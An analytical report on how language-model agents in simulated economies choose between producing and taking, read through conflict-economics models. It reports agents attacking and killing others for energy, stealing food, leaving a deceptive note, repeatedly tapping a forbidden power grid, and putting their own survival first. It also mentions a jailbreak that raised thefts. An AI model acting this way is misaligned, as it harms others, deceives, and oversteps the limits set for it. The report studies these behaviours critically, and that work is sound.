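# Taking and Producing in Simulated Economies of Language-Model Agents

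## The economic model of taking and producing, and how the simulations work

Simulated economies of language-model agents are computer simulations in which programs driven by large language models gather food, earn money, trade, give, rob and fight. Researchers began building them in 2023. In the earliest ones, the agents mostly chatted. Later designs gave agents resources they could run out of, such as an energy level that falls every turn or a bank balance that has to cover the next day's costs. An agent in these simulations can survive either by producing or by taking. Producing adds to the total that everybody lives on, through gathering, farming or paid work. Taking means gaining a resource at another's expense without consent. It includes theft and attack, and also less obvious acts like over-harvesting a shared pond or shutting others out of it.

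Economists modeled the choice between producing and taking long before language models existed. In their model, each party splits its effort between making wealth and seizing it, and a few parameters, such as how strongly extra weapons improve the odds of winning, determine how much effort is wasted. These parameters have been hard to measure. In *Economics of Conflict*, a survey of the field, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007) knew of no empirical estimates of the function that relates weapons to the chance of victory. A simulated town that logs every theft might supply such estimates, depending on whether the parameters come from the agents' behavior or were set by the people who programmed the town.

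### How an agent acts in a simulated world

This line of work starts with *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which put twenty-five agents into Smallville, a simulated small town in the style of the game The Sims. The agents planned their days, gossiped about an election and came to a Valentine's Day party that the researchers had suggested to only one of them.

In this literature, an agent is a language model run in a loop. The model only continues text and keeps nothing from one call to the next, so each turn a surrounding program writes a prompt for it to read. The prompt describes the world, the available actions, the character to play, what the agent can see and what has happened so far. The model replies with text that includes the name of an action. The program checks whether the rules allow that action, updates the state of the world and writes the next prompt.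 *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same cycle for simulated economies in general, in which agents observe and choose, validators check that the choices are feasible, an engine executes them together, and the world publishes its next state.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) places agents on a grid, where each sees the 5×5 patch around it. Moving takes 2 units of energy, staying put takes 1, and reproducing takes 150. An agent dies when its energy reaches zero. The prompt describes the surroundings and the available actions but gives no instruction to survive.

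*From Language to Action* (2025), a review of such systems, lists four standard parts: a profile, a memory, planning and action. The profile, or persona, is the character that the prompt assigns. In Smallville it was a paragraph of prose, saying for example that John Lin keeps a pharmacy, likes helping people, lives with his wife and son, and thinks well of the old man next door. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), which is set in a larger town, gives agents roles such as resource strategist or conflict mediator. These roles affect how an agent describes its job but don't limit which actions it can take. The persona matters a lot because little else often distinguishes the agents. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) describes the common arrangement as separate sessions of a model, each with its own prompt. All twenty-five people in Smallville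 ran on the same version of ChatGPT, with different text in their prompts. A textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), warns that one word in a personality description can fundamentally change how an agent acts.

The prompt has limited room, so the program must choose which memories to include. In Park and colleagues' design, it records every observation in a list called the memory stream. Before each decision, it scores the entries and puts the highest-scoring ones in the prompt. The score is the sum of recency, importance and relevance, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. Before scaling, recency falls by 0.5% for every game hour since the program last retrieved the entry, or about 11% a day. Importance is the model's own rating from 1 to 10; it rated tidying a room 2 and asking a crush out on a date 8. Relevance measures how close the entry's meaning is to the current situation. The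 program also periodically prompts the model to draw general conclusions from recent events and adds them to the list as new memories.

Emergence World adds a separate record of relationships, with labels for trust, alliance and conflict. *The Energy Society* (2026) uses a simpler design that puts a log of past actions into the prompt. These differences affect taking because a victim cannot retaliate for a robbery if the entry for it scores too low to reach the prompt.

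Planning keeps an agent's actions consistent over time. Park and colleagues found that without it, an agent would eat lunch at noon, again at half past twelve and again at one. Agents act through tool calls, structured requests that name one of the operations the program offers and fill in the details, such as where to go, what message to send or which neighbour to punch. Emergence World has more than 120 tools, and some work only in certain places. An agent can vote only at the town hall and file a complaint only at the police station. The program enforces these conditions, so a call that fails one does nothing. Similarly, an agent cannot steal if the programmers wrote no means of stealing, although Emergence World does let agents write new tools if a vote approves them.

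Park and colleagues caution that when they write of an agent going somewhere or doing something, they are using shorthand and not implying human-like agency. The same applies to "steals" and "refuses" in this report.

### Splitting resources between production and fighting

According to Garfinkel and Skaperdas, the economist Trygve Haavelmo was the first to model the choice between production and appropriation, in 1954, but other economists ignored his model. Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman led the revival decades later. Skaperdas (1992) showed that conflict is not inevitable, even without property rights and even if the parties meet only once. These production-appropriation models all drop the usual assumption that property is safe.

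The simplest version has two parties, each with resources R. Party 1 puts F₁ into fighting, a word that here covers defence as well as attack, and the remaining R − F₁ into production. Party 2 does the same with F₂. Everything they produce goes into one pot of size 2R − F₁ − F₂, and party 1's share of the pot is

p₁ = F₁ᵐ / (F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ)

with the rest going to party 2. Economists call this formula a contest success function. The exponent m, the decisiveness, sets how strongly extra fighting effort pays. One can also read p₁ as party 1's probability of winning the whole pot, and for parties that are indifferent to risk the two readings come to the same thing. As m grows without limit, the formula turns into a rule that the stronger side always wins, which is how Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, fitted the classical equations of military combat into the same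 family.

How much will each party spend on fighting? Party 1 wants share times pot to be as large as possible, taking F₂ as given. It is easiest to work with logarithms. One more unit of fighting raises the logarithm of party 1's share at the rate m(1 − p₁)/F₁, and lowers the logarithm of the pot at the rate 1/(2R − F₁ − F₂). At the best choice the two rates are equal. Since the parties are identical, look for a solution in which both choose the same F. Then p₁ is one half and the condition becomes

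m/(2F) = 1/(2(R − F))

which rearranges to m(R − F) = F, and so

F = mR/(1 + m).

Many treatments keep m at or below 1 for technical reasons. In this version the solution also holds above 1, because the gain from fighting, measured in logarithms, keeps falling as F₁ rises whatever m is. With R = 100 the formula gives:

| Decisiveness m | Share won by a side that fights twice as hard | Resources each party spends on fighting | What each party ends up with |
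|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | one third | 66.7 |
| 1 | 67% | one half | 50 |
| 2 | 80% | two thirds | 33.3 |

All of the fighting is waste, because each party still gets half of a pot that is now smaller. If neither had armed, each would have had 100.

Yet disarmament is not stable under this formula. If neither side puts anything into fighting, either one could win the whole prize instead of half by putting in a tiny amount. Hirshleifer thought this a crucial flaw, since people do sometimes leave one another alone, and proposed an alternative in which success depends on the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio. A tiny attack then brings only a tiny advantage. In one of Hirshleifer's numerical examples, with a fixed prize of 100, both sides put nothing into fighting and split the prize, and neither has a reason to deviate. In *Swords or Plowshares?*, Grossman and Kim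 (1995) also reached a peaceful equilibrium, by treating offensive weapons and fortifications as different goods. So a line or two of source code can determine whether a simulated world has a peaceful equilibrium. If agents keep the peace under a ratio rule, they are not playing the equilibrium, and something outside the basic model has to explain why.

Unequal parties are easy to misread in a simulation log. Suppose m is 1, the rich party has 120 and the poor one has 80. In the model, both parties put 50 into fighting and end up with 50, an equalising tendency that Hirshleifer named the paradox of power. The poor party has then put 63% of its resources into fighting and the rich one 42%. An observer could easily call the poor party more aggressive, though both are maximising the same thing. Differences in skill have a similar effect. If both parties have equal resources but party 1 is four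 times as productive, party 2 puts twice as much into fighting and takes two thirds of the output, because it gives up less production by fighting.

Hirshleifer (1995) argued in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* that anarchy lasts only if decisiveness is low enough and incomes stay above the minimum needed to live. In the table, if each party needs an income of 40 to survive, two self-interested parties can live side by side at m = 1, but at m = 2 they devote so much to arms that they starve.

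### Costs, exposure, destruction and punishment

A simulation needs more parameters than m. Taking may have a cost c, such as the energy used in an attack. Only a share θ of a party's holdings may be exposed, with the rest kept in a house or an account that no tool can reach. Fighting may destroy a share δ of the goods at stake, so that predation reduces total wealth as well as moving it, as in *Predation and Accumulation*, a model of two dynasties in which one may prey on the other. The taker suffers a punishment of size s with probability q. Together with decisiveness, these are the technology parameters, the features of a world that set the payoff of taking.

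Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2021), in *Self-enforcing peace agreements that preserve the status quo*, built exposure and destruction into the model for the case m = 1. If destruction falls only on the exposed goods, the same steps as before give, for any m,

F = mθ(1 − δ)R / [(1 + m)θ(1 − δ) + 2(1 − θ)].

At m = 1 with nothing destroyed, parties spend half of their resources on fighting when all output is exposed, and a quarter when only half is exposed. If fighting also destroys half of the exposed goods, that quarter falls to one sixth. But when all output is exposed (θ = 1), δ drops out of the formula. Destruction then reduces what a party could win and what it gives up by not producing in the same proportion, so the party has no reason to fight less. Destruction deters fighting only when some output is safe, because fighting doesn't reduce the value of that output.

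That result assumes the parties fight. Garfinkel and Syropoulos also let them choose peace, in which case each keeps its own output. If war destroys nothing, peace never holds. Heavier destruction and safer property both make peace easier to sustain, provided the parties' initial resources are not too unequal.

### The decision on a single turn

Few agents in a simulated town sit down to divide a budget between guns and butter. They choose one action at a time, gather or rob, and for this the economics of crime offers a closer fit. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Written with the parameters above, an agent takes when

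p·θ·V·(1 − δ) − c − q·s − κ > w

where V is the victim's holdings, p the chance that the attempt succeeds, and w what the same turn would earn by producing. The remaining symbol, κ, stands for reluctance: the gain that an agent will forgo rather than take from another. Becker wanted to do without anything of the kind. In that theory offenders differ from other people in their benefits and costs, not in their basic motivation. For language models the term is hard to avoid, since developers train them to decline harmful requests and a prompt can strengthen or loosen the habit.

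In an example with invented numbers, a victim holds 40 units, half of them exposed, and a tenth of the loot is lost in the struggle, so a successful robbery yields 18. With a 60% chance of success, the expected loot is 10.8. The attempt costs 2, and a 30% chance of a fine of 10 takes off another 3, which leaves 5.8. If gathering would yield 4, robbery is ahead by 1.8. Assuming the agent calculated correctly, its reluctance κ is below 1.8 if it robs and at least 1.8 if it gathers. If gathering would yield 6 instead, even an agent with no reluctance would gather, so its choice gives no information about κ. A town may therefore be peaceful only because gathering yields more than robbery.

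Decisiveness, m, affects p, the chance that taking succeeds, but only if the victim can fight back. If a theft tool always works, p is 1 and there is no m to measure. The rule also covers only the current turn. Agents with memories may retaliate later, and under this formula an agent that leaves a neighbour alone for fear of reprisals looks the same as one that has scruples about taking.

Punishment enters the rule only as the product of q and s, so a likely small fine deters as much as an unlikely large one if the product is the same. Becker noted that people with judicial experience believe the chance of conviction matters more than the size of the sentence. It is not clear that either view applies to software. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026), which rebuilt Emergence World to test law enforcement in it, points out that language-model agents do not fear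 punishment, may not remember it, and act from a prompt and a profile instead of from interests of their own. A program could therefore fine an agent for every theft without affecting its choice to steal.

### What the experimenter writes and what the agents add

The designers of a simulation set its technology parameters. On the survival grid described earlier, moving costs twice as much as standing still because the researchers set the two costs at 2 and 1, so the ratio is not a finding. A high rate of theft may likewise mainly reflect the designers' choices, if they made robbery low-cost, certain to succeed and unpunished. At most, a simulation can show how the agents respond to the parameters: whether they take more when more is exposed, whether a higher cost deters them, and what value of κ would account for the pattern. Turning those responses into estimates, and comparing the agents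 with people whom experimenters have placed in a laboratory state of nature, as in *An Experimental Investigation of Hobbesian Jungles*, is a separate problem.

The language model sometimes controls part of the world as well as the agents. In Smallville, when an agent made espresso, the program prompted the model for what should happen to the coffee machine, then changed the machine's state from "off" to "brewing coffee" based on the output. If the model also determined whether a lock holds, the agents would have no fixed p to respond to.

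Agents also respond to the world the prompt describes, which may differ from the one the program runs. The first season of Emergence World had a constitution, a police station and a tool for reporting crimes. Hyland-Wood and colleagues explain that reports had no effect and nobody was ever punished, because the researchers wanted to know how far agents keep to rules without enforcement. In the notation above, q·s was zero, but the text the agents read suggested that the law was enforced. An agent that didn't steal may have been reluctant to steal, or may have expected a punishment that the program could not deliver.

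The experimenter writes the agent's persona as well as setting the fines and energy costs. Reluctance, κ, is a trait of the agent and not of the world, but the agent is a model together with its prompt. The same model may well show a different κ with a different persona, so an estimate of κ describes the model and prompt together rather than the model alone.

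## Simulations where agents can kill for energy or share it

Reluctance, κ, is easiest to observe in a world where nothing else restrains an agent. In August 2025, Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami came close to building such a world in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, the source of the survival grid described earlier. In their harshest test, two agents with little energy share a grid that has no food, and either can kill the other without penalty. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, attacked in 83.3% of these trials. The experiment can't establish that language models put their own survival first, though later papers cite the result as evidence that they do.

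### The rules of the survival grid

The grid has 30×30 cells, some of which hold an energy source. An agent that steps onto a source gains 50 units, and the source disappears. At the rates given earlier, one source provides enough energy for 25 moves, and three provide enough for an offspring. Sending a message uses 1 unit, and agents can reproduce only while fewer than 60 of them are alive. An agent can also give energy to any agent it sees. The prompt lists this option together with the option to "attack and kill other agents in your local view to get their energy". In preliminary runs, Masumori and Ikegami tried the wordings "attack" and "attack and eliminate" instead, and the agents behaved much the same.

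Each turn, an agent fills in a form with one line for a movement and separate, optional lines for sharing and attacking. Attacking uses no energy, and an agent can rob and gather in the same turn. It therefore gives up no earnings by robbing, however much food there is, so w is zero in the one-turn rule.

Even without an instruction to survive, the prompt isn't neutral, because it resembles the opening of many stories in the human writing that models learn from. The agents are told that they will die if their energy runs out, see every turn who has attacked them, and are asked for their "thoughts and feelings" before each decision.

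Masumori and Ikegami first ran populations of agents for 1,000 steps. When food was plentiful, the agents reproduced and gave one another energy without being instructed to. In one prompt from these runs, an agent aged 20 had 343 units of energy, a living descendant and ten energy sources in view, in a population of 24. The agent stayed where it was and wrote that it was holding position for "environmental assessment", much as it had on the turns before. Masumori and Ikegami write that agents rarely ignored food, but this one did. It also did not reproduce, though it had enough energy to do so twice. This is only one turn of one agent, but the behavior looks more like a model repeating its own notes than like a drive to eat and multiply.

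### Two agents and no food

In the two-agent trials, each agent starts with 20 units of energy and there is none to gather, so neither can add to the total. An agent that stays still and silent can last about 20 turns. If it kills the other agent straight away, it can last about twice as long.

| Model | Trials with an attack | Probable count | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 5 of 6 | 36% to 99.6% |
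| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 3 of 6 | 12% to 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 3 of 6 | 12% to 88% |
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% each | 0 of 6 each | 0% to 46% each |

Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83.3% of its trials. In many other trials, the two agents searched together for nonexistent food until both starved. One agent that attacked told its neighbour, "I am forced to attack due to my low energy. No hard feelings."

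The counts in the table are inferred from the percentages, which are all multiples of one sixth and so suggest six trials for each model. With so few trials, the true rates are very uncertain. A model with five attacks in six trials might attack only about a third of the time, and a model with no attacks in six trials might still attack in almost half of a longer series. The evidence for peaceful behavior is stronger when the five non-attacking models are combined. If they all behaved alike, no attacks in 30 trials would put the true rate below about 12%. But the difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro and any one of these five could easily be due to chance.

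The trial is still useful for measuring reluctance, because it removes nearly every other term from the one-turn rule. As the prompt describes it, an attack always succeeds, and the attacker takes all the victim's energy, loses none of its own and goes unpunished. With no food to gather, the condition for taking reduces to V > κ, where V is the victim's energy and κ is the attacker's reluctance. An agent that attacks on the first turn therefore has a reluctance below about 20 units, and one that never attacks has a reluctance of at least 20 or so. The trial can't measure decisiveness, m, because that requires victims with weapons. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) sets up such a game, in which an attacker wins only if it has more military blocks than its target.

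Two complications remain even in this simple setting. The prompt lists a neighbour's position but not its energy, so agents had to guess at V. Each agent also faced a neighbour that could kill it without penalty. A self-interested agent would therefore attack first to protect itself as well as to gain energy, and the one-turn rule doesn't account for self-protection. In one trial, one reason an agent gave for attacking was that its neighbour had already attacked it. A victim could not have written this if attacks always killed, so either some attacks failed or the model misdescribed what had happened.

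### Instinct, model size and the word "game"

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that every model showed some kind of survival instinct, with some preserving themselves and others favouring offspring or the welfare of the group. This definition is so wide that killing a neighbour and feeding it are both evidence of the instinct, and it is hard to think of any sensible behavior that would count against it. If a survival instinct instead means putting one's own survival first, the trials mostly count against the claim, because killing was the only way to gain energy and five of the eight models never did it. In *The Energy Society*, agents began donating energy to reactivate others when the designers switched from a competitive to a cooperative setting, and some even deactivated themselves by doing so.

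The claim that larger models were more aggressive is even weaker, because only one of the four pairs of models supports it. Each pair consists of a larger and a smaller model from the same company. GPT-4o attacked in five trials and GPT-4o-mini in none, a gap that chance would produce only about 1.5% of the time. The two Gemini models each attacked in three trials, and neither the two GPT-4.1 models nor the two Claude models attacked in any.

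In another test, the prompt told an agent to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps, but the only route crossed a zone that the prompt described as lethal. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied in a third of the trials, while three of the larger models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, always complied.

When Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game." to the prompt, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3% (five of six) to 16.7% (one of six), while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. They read GPT-4o's drop as a sign that its earlier attacks came from a real survival instinct and not from playing to win. That is possible, but a model that simply continues text to fit the scene could also attack in a desperate scene and hold back in a friendly game. The drop may also be due to chance. If the added sentence made no difference,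 a split at least this uneven would still occur about 8% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, their text reports no aggression under the default wording, but their table gives an attack rate of 50%.

Later papers tend to omit these qualifications when they cite the result. Masumori (2026), in *OpenLife*, writes that agents under scarcity put self-preservation, even attacking competitors, before assigned tasks. This combines two experiments, one in which agents attacked others but had no assigned task, and another in which agents abandoned the treasure but had no competitor to attack. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, reports attack rates above 80% for both GPT-4o and Gemini, but the rate for both Gemini models was 50%.

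### The same models in other worlds

Pasichnyk's own experiment suggests that peacefulness is not a fixed property of a model family. Sixteen agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet could gather, trade, rest, train or attack on a 9×9 grid. An attack cost one token and did damage that depended on the attacker's strength. The published rules don't mention loot, so the most an attacker could gain was one fewer competitor for food. The prompt gave no advice on strategy. The agents attacked one another between 19 and 85 times per run, whereas the two Claude models on the survival grid had never attacked.

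The two studies used different Claude models in worlds that differed in nearly every respect. Pasichnyk also ran a version in which agents could reproduce and send messages, on a smaller grid and for 40 turns instead of 60. The same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made no attacks there. Pasichnyk attributes this to competition for mates, but this was a single run in which several things changed at once. Still, the result shows that an estimate of κ from either version alone would be badly wrong for the other.

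In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents can take energy from each other without killing. Twenty agents start on a 50×50 grid, each with 50 units of energy and at most 100 turns to live. They can give energy to a nearby agent or take a chosen amount from it, and they can leave written notes that later generations read. The designers assigned each agent personality traits, including dominance and honesty, partly to offset the cooperative habits that developers train into language models. Even so, sharing was common under all conditions and hostile acts were rare.

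In one early quarrel, the agent being11 twice took 5 units of energy from being14. Being14 took energy back, announced that it would defend itself and kept watch, and being11 went north to avoid conflict. The threat of retaliation seems to have helped deter being11, which it couldn't have done if the first attack had been fatal. Another agent left a note falsely warning that food was sparse in the south, and its reasoning shows that it hoped to have the area to itself. No energy changed hands, so a count of thefts would miss this attempt to take by deception.

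None of this work replicates the two-agent trial on current models. Pasichnyk used a Claude model from 2024, and the main runs of *TerraLingua* used a relatively small open model, a version of Qwen trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. It is still unknown whether the models of late 2026 would kill for 20 units of energy.

### Stealing food from people

*Survival Games* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the victims human identities, whereas those on the survival grid are agents with numbers for names. The simulation traps a robot servant, its owner Klaus Mueller and a neighbour called Isabella Rodriguez in an isolated town with a fixed stock of food. GPT-4o plays the two humans, and the researchers vary the language model that plays the robot. Each character needs three meals a day to stay healthy and starts with 15 units of food, enough for five days.

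The prompt encourages theft, so a robot's stealing can't be called spontaneous. It tells the robot that one can "take other people's food by robbing or stealing", and presents this as a matter of ability, not morality. It also describes the situation as zero-sum and adds, "Avoiding death is always your top priority."

Yet in the main experiment, with three runs per model, no robot stole anything.

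| Model playing the robot | Days survived | Food left at death, of 15 | Ethical violations per run | Thefts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 4.3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.0 | 12.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2.3 | 12.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 2.0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.3 | 10.3 | 0 | 0 |

The robots starved early with most of their food uneaten, so the runs hardly tested what a model does when it has nothing left. The runs also give little support to the paper's main claim that DeepSeek models often hoarded while OpenAI models showed restraint. The classification of violations has no category for hoarding, and DeepSeek-V3 died with about as much food as GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1, supposedly the worst offender, had the least food left of all. Spying set it apart, making up 3.7 of its 4.3 violations per run. A language model assigned these labels, and it counted even a plan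 to watch the owner for chances to secure extra food as spying.

Theft appeared when the researchers cut the robot's food to 0 units and gave its owner 10 and the neighbour 100. They collected ten plans for the first day from each model. DeepSeek-R1's plans contained 17 thefts, o4-mini's contained 2 and DeepSeek-V3's none. Adding a prompt about ethics brought every count to zero. In the one-turn rule, this division of food lowers w, since the robot has no food of its own to live on, and raises V, since a neighbour holds far more than she can eat. R1 and V3 faced the same conditions, so the difference between them looks like a difference in κ. But the program never carried out the plans. A plan that mentions stealing in several daily activities also counts several times, so R1's 17 thefts don't represent 17 separate decisions to steal.

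The ranking of OpenAI and DeepSeek reversed when Chen and colleagues used a jailbreak, a prompt written to override a model's training. In these runs, the program automatically fed starving characters if they had food left. Without the jailbreak, none of the four models tested committed any violations, not even DeepSeek-R1. With it, GPT-4o committed 244 violations, the most of any model, and the two OpenAI models stole 18 and 19 times, compared with 8 and 16 times for the two DeepSeek models.

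### Whether agents spare those like themselves

In people and animals, reluctance to take often depends on who the victim is. Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues tested whether the same holds for GPT-4o-mini in *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies* (2026). They used Sugarscape, a simulated world from the 1990s in which agents live on sugar that regrows on a grid. They ran 135 simulations with different grid sizes and amounts of sugar, each starting with 50 agents and lasting up to 200 steps.

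Every agent carries a number between −1 and 1, which its offspring inherit with small changes. Agents see one another's numbers and read in the prompt that a larger difference makes two agents more aggressive towards each other. If an agent attacks a neighbour, the winner takes all the loser's sugar and the loser dies.

The instruction had almost no effect. Agents differed from their adjacent neighbours by an average of 0.645 when they attacked and 0.606 when they did something else. Similarity explained less than 0.1% of the variation in attacks. Some of the highest attack rates occurred between agents whose numbers were both close to −1, although the prompt implied that such similar agents should spare each other. Agents also attacked neighbours with strongly negative numbers more often than those with strongly positive ones. Moroni and colleagues suspect that the model associates a minus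 sign with threat, which would mean that the notation influenced the choice of victims more than the kinship rule did.

The fights are contested, unlike the killings on the survival grid, but the richer side wins nearly every time because an agent's strength is its sugar plus a random number between 0 and 1. This is close to the limiting case of the contest success function in which the stronger side always wins. The agents couldn't respond to this because the prompt included neither their neighbours' sugar nor how the program decides a fight, so an agent that attacked risked its life without knowing the odds.

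Moroni and colleagues nonetheless report what they call emergent combat rationality. For each pair of adjacent agents, they calculated whether attacking would yield more on average than gathering. Agents attacked in 1.41% of the cases where attacking would yield more and in 1.03% of the cases where it wouldn't. They attacked most often when they were far richer than the neighbour, and the attackers won 58.5% of their fights. Moroni and colleagues suggest that agents estimated the strength of others, perhaps from memories of earlier fights. A simpler possibility is that agents responded to their own sugar, which they know. An agent with a large reserve is usually richer than its neighbour, so if its own wealth affects the decision at all, attacks will correlate with advantage without any estimate of the neighbour. The calculation also counts an agent's death only as the loss of its sugar,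 which makes attacking look better than it would to an agent trying to stay alive.

Attack rates of about 1% understate how often the model chose to attack, because the researchers counted every adjacent pair at every step, including steps on which an agent was travelling and the program did not query the model. Among the decisions the model made with a neighbour next to it, 3,801 of 49,790 were attacks, or 7.6%.

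This affects the comparison with Masumori and Ikegami, who saw no attacks from GPT-4o-mini. Moroni and colleagues treat the two results as consistent evidence that the model is not very aggressive. But the survival-grid figures are rates per trial, and each trial contains many decisions. If agents move every turn, 20 units last ten turns, so two agents make about twenty decisions between them. If they also stay within reach of each other and the chance of attacking is the same at every decision, a 7.6% chance per decision would produce an attack in about 80% of trials, and six peaceful trials in a row would be very unlikely. So GPT-4o-mini was probably more aggressive in Sugarscape, perhaps because its prompt there discussed aggression. By the same arithmetic, GPT-4o's 83.3%, the highest rate in the table, requires a chance of just under 9% per decision.

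### Hunger and wealth as causes of attack

In Sugarscape, agents attacked slightly more when food was short. Attacks made up 4–5% of decisions on the poorest maps and 2–3% on the richest.

Pasichnyk's runs are at most weak evidence of the opposite effect. As the food each agent needed per turn rose from 2 units to 7, the number of attacks fell from about 80 to 19, but hungry agents also died sooner and had fewer turns in which to attack. Attacks made up about 12–13% of all actions at the lowest level of need and 9.5% at the highest, a small difference given only one or two runs at each level.

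*TerraLingua* reports that groups of agents fought over territory and took energy to assert dominance most often in the version with abundant food. The designers suggest that abundance relieves the pressure to cooperate. But agents in that version also saw the last 20 time steps instead of one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of food. At the level of individual agents, aggression was highest in a version where food was scarce and agents couldn't read one another's notes.

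Such results may also disagree because, under the one-turn rule, more food in the world has two opposing effects. It raises w, what an agent can earn by gathering, which makes robbery less attractive. It also raises V, what there is to steal from a neighbour, which makes robbery more attractive. Which effect is larger depends on the world's rules. An experiment on scarcity would need to change either w or V and hold the other fixed.

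A run in *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) happens to come close. Four agents could draw power from a shared battery but were forbidden to tap a nearby power grid. When the battery was empty, all four moved to the grid access point in the same turn and tapped the grid repeatedly until the simulation ended. One of them, with 17 units of power left, called this ethically questionable before doing it. The grid was no more valuable than before, but the permitted alternative was now worth nothing. In terms of the rule, the agents' reluctance was enough to keep them off the grid while the battery lasted, but smaller than the grid's value to them once the battery was empty.

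## Simulations where agents farm, trade or rob

On the survival grid, an agent could rob and gather in the same turn, and the prompt gave its victim no way to resist. In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a world of nine agents in which an agent that robs gives up that day's work and the victim can fight back. At first the agents mostly rob one another, but robbery declines as one after another submits, until a single agent rules all the rest. Dai and colleagues see a parallel with Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who argued that people would escape a war of all against all by handing authority to a sovereign. The prompts already contain much of Hobbes's story, which makes it hard to accept the work as an example of social order that forms spontaneously, as *Beyond Static Responses* (2025), a survey of simulations for social science, describes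 it.

Dai and colleagues first presented the work at a workshop in 2024 and revised it in October 2026. The revision includes the prompts that agents receive after one has submitted to another, and these prompts matter a great deal. It also pools 85 runs to compare behavior before and after a ruler emerges, and replies to a philosopher's objections to social simulations in general. It renames the agents' "intelligence" setting "behavioral predictability", which is more accurate because the setting controls how random the model's output is. The agents still run on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023.

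### Who wins a robbery

Each agent starts with 10 units of land and 2 units of food, and eats 1 unit of food a day. Once a day it can farm, offer a trade, rob another agent of food or land, or donate. Farming yields the agent's land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1, so 10 units of land bring in 5 units of food on average. The target of a robbery replies with either "concede" or "resist". If it resists, the program picks the winner at random, with odds that depend on the difference in strength between the two agents through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function. In its standard form, the robber's chance of winning is

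p = 1 / (1 + e^−(S₁ − S₂))

where S₁ is the robber's strength and S₂ the victim's.

Hirshleifer's alternative contest success function also uses a difference, but there each party chooses its fighting effort. In Artificial Leviathan, the program draws each agent's strength once, from a normal distribution with mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.2, and never changes it. The agents cannot arm, so they have no budget to divide between farming and fighting. Strength also has little effect on who wins. The odds are close to even for most pairs, and an agent at 1.1, two standard deviations above the mean, beats one at 0.3, two below it, only 69% of the time.

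Two other traits, aggressiveness and covetousness, affect behavior only through the prompt. The program draws aggressiveness from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and covetousness from one with mean 1.25 and standard deviation 5. Yet the prompt gives their ranges as −1 to 1 and 1.1 to 1.6. Unless the program trims the values, about a third of the agents get an aggressiveness outside the stated range, and 96% get a covetousness outside it, such as −3. Both traits correlated only weakly with behavior. Dai and colleagues suggest that language models respond little to individual words, but the mismatched ranges could also explain the weak correlations.

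The rest of the prompt describes the agent as self-centered and free of ethical restraint, and ranks glory above self-preservation. It also says that an agent with less than 1 unit of food has to rob, which is false, because an agent with land can always farm. No agent donated anything in any run, and Dai and colleagues count this as a success in modeling selfish agents.

### A robbery on the first day

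Suppose that on the first day an agent considers robbing a neighbour of equal strength who holds 2 units of food. The neighbour will probably resist, because the prompt includes advice not to concede to an attacker one has never lost to. Dai and colleagues don't report how much a winning robber takes, so assume the best case for the robber, that the winner takes everything. The expected haul is then 0.5 × 2 = 1 unit of food, compared with 5 from a day's farming.

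With no other losses, the one-turn rule from the first section becomes 1 − κ > 5. An agent would rob for food here only if its reluctance κ were below −4, meaning that it would give up more than 4 units of food to be able to rob. Robbery breaks even only if the neighbour has at least 10 units of food, or at least 5 if the neighbour concedes without a fight.

Land is a better target. If the winner took all 10 units, the robber could expect to gain 5 units of land, which would produce an extra 2.5 units of food on each later day of farming. Two such days would make up for the lost harvest. But Dai and colleagues imply that a robber who meets resistance risks losing its own land or food, and if the two agents are equally strong, that risk could cancel the gain.

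Hunger is therefore a poor explanation for the early robberies. Nine farmers would grow about 45 units of food a day and eat 9, although Dai and colleagues call the starting position a state of scarcity. Only one harvest in ten falls short of one day's food. Robbers do have status to gain, since according to the prompt a successful robbery often strengthens an agent's social position and farming doesn't. Ignorance may also play a part, because the prompt doesn't give the yield of farming and an agent that has never farmed has no harvest in its memory. An estimate of κ from these robberies would reflect the promise of status and the agents' lack of information as well as any willingness to take.

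### How one agent comes to rule

In the run that Dai and colleagues describe in detail, robbery at first stayed above 60% of all actions. They put trade and farming at around 30%, which must mean the two combined. Robbery fell and farming rose as agents began to submit to others, and by day 21 all the others had submitted to one agent. After that, robbery kept falling, and farming and trade kept rising. All four baseline runs ended with a single ruler.

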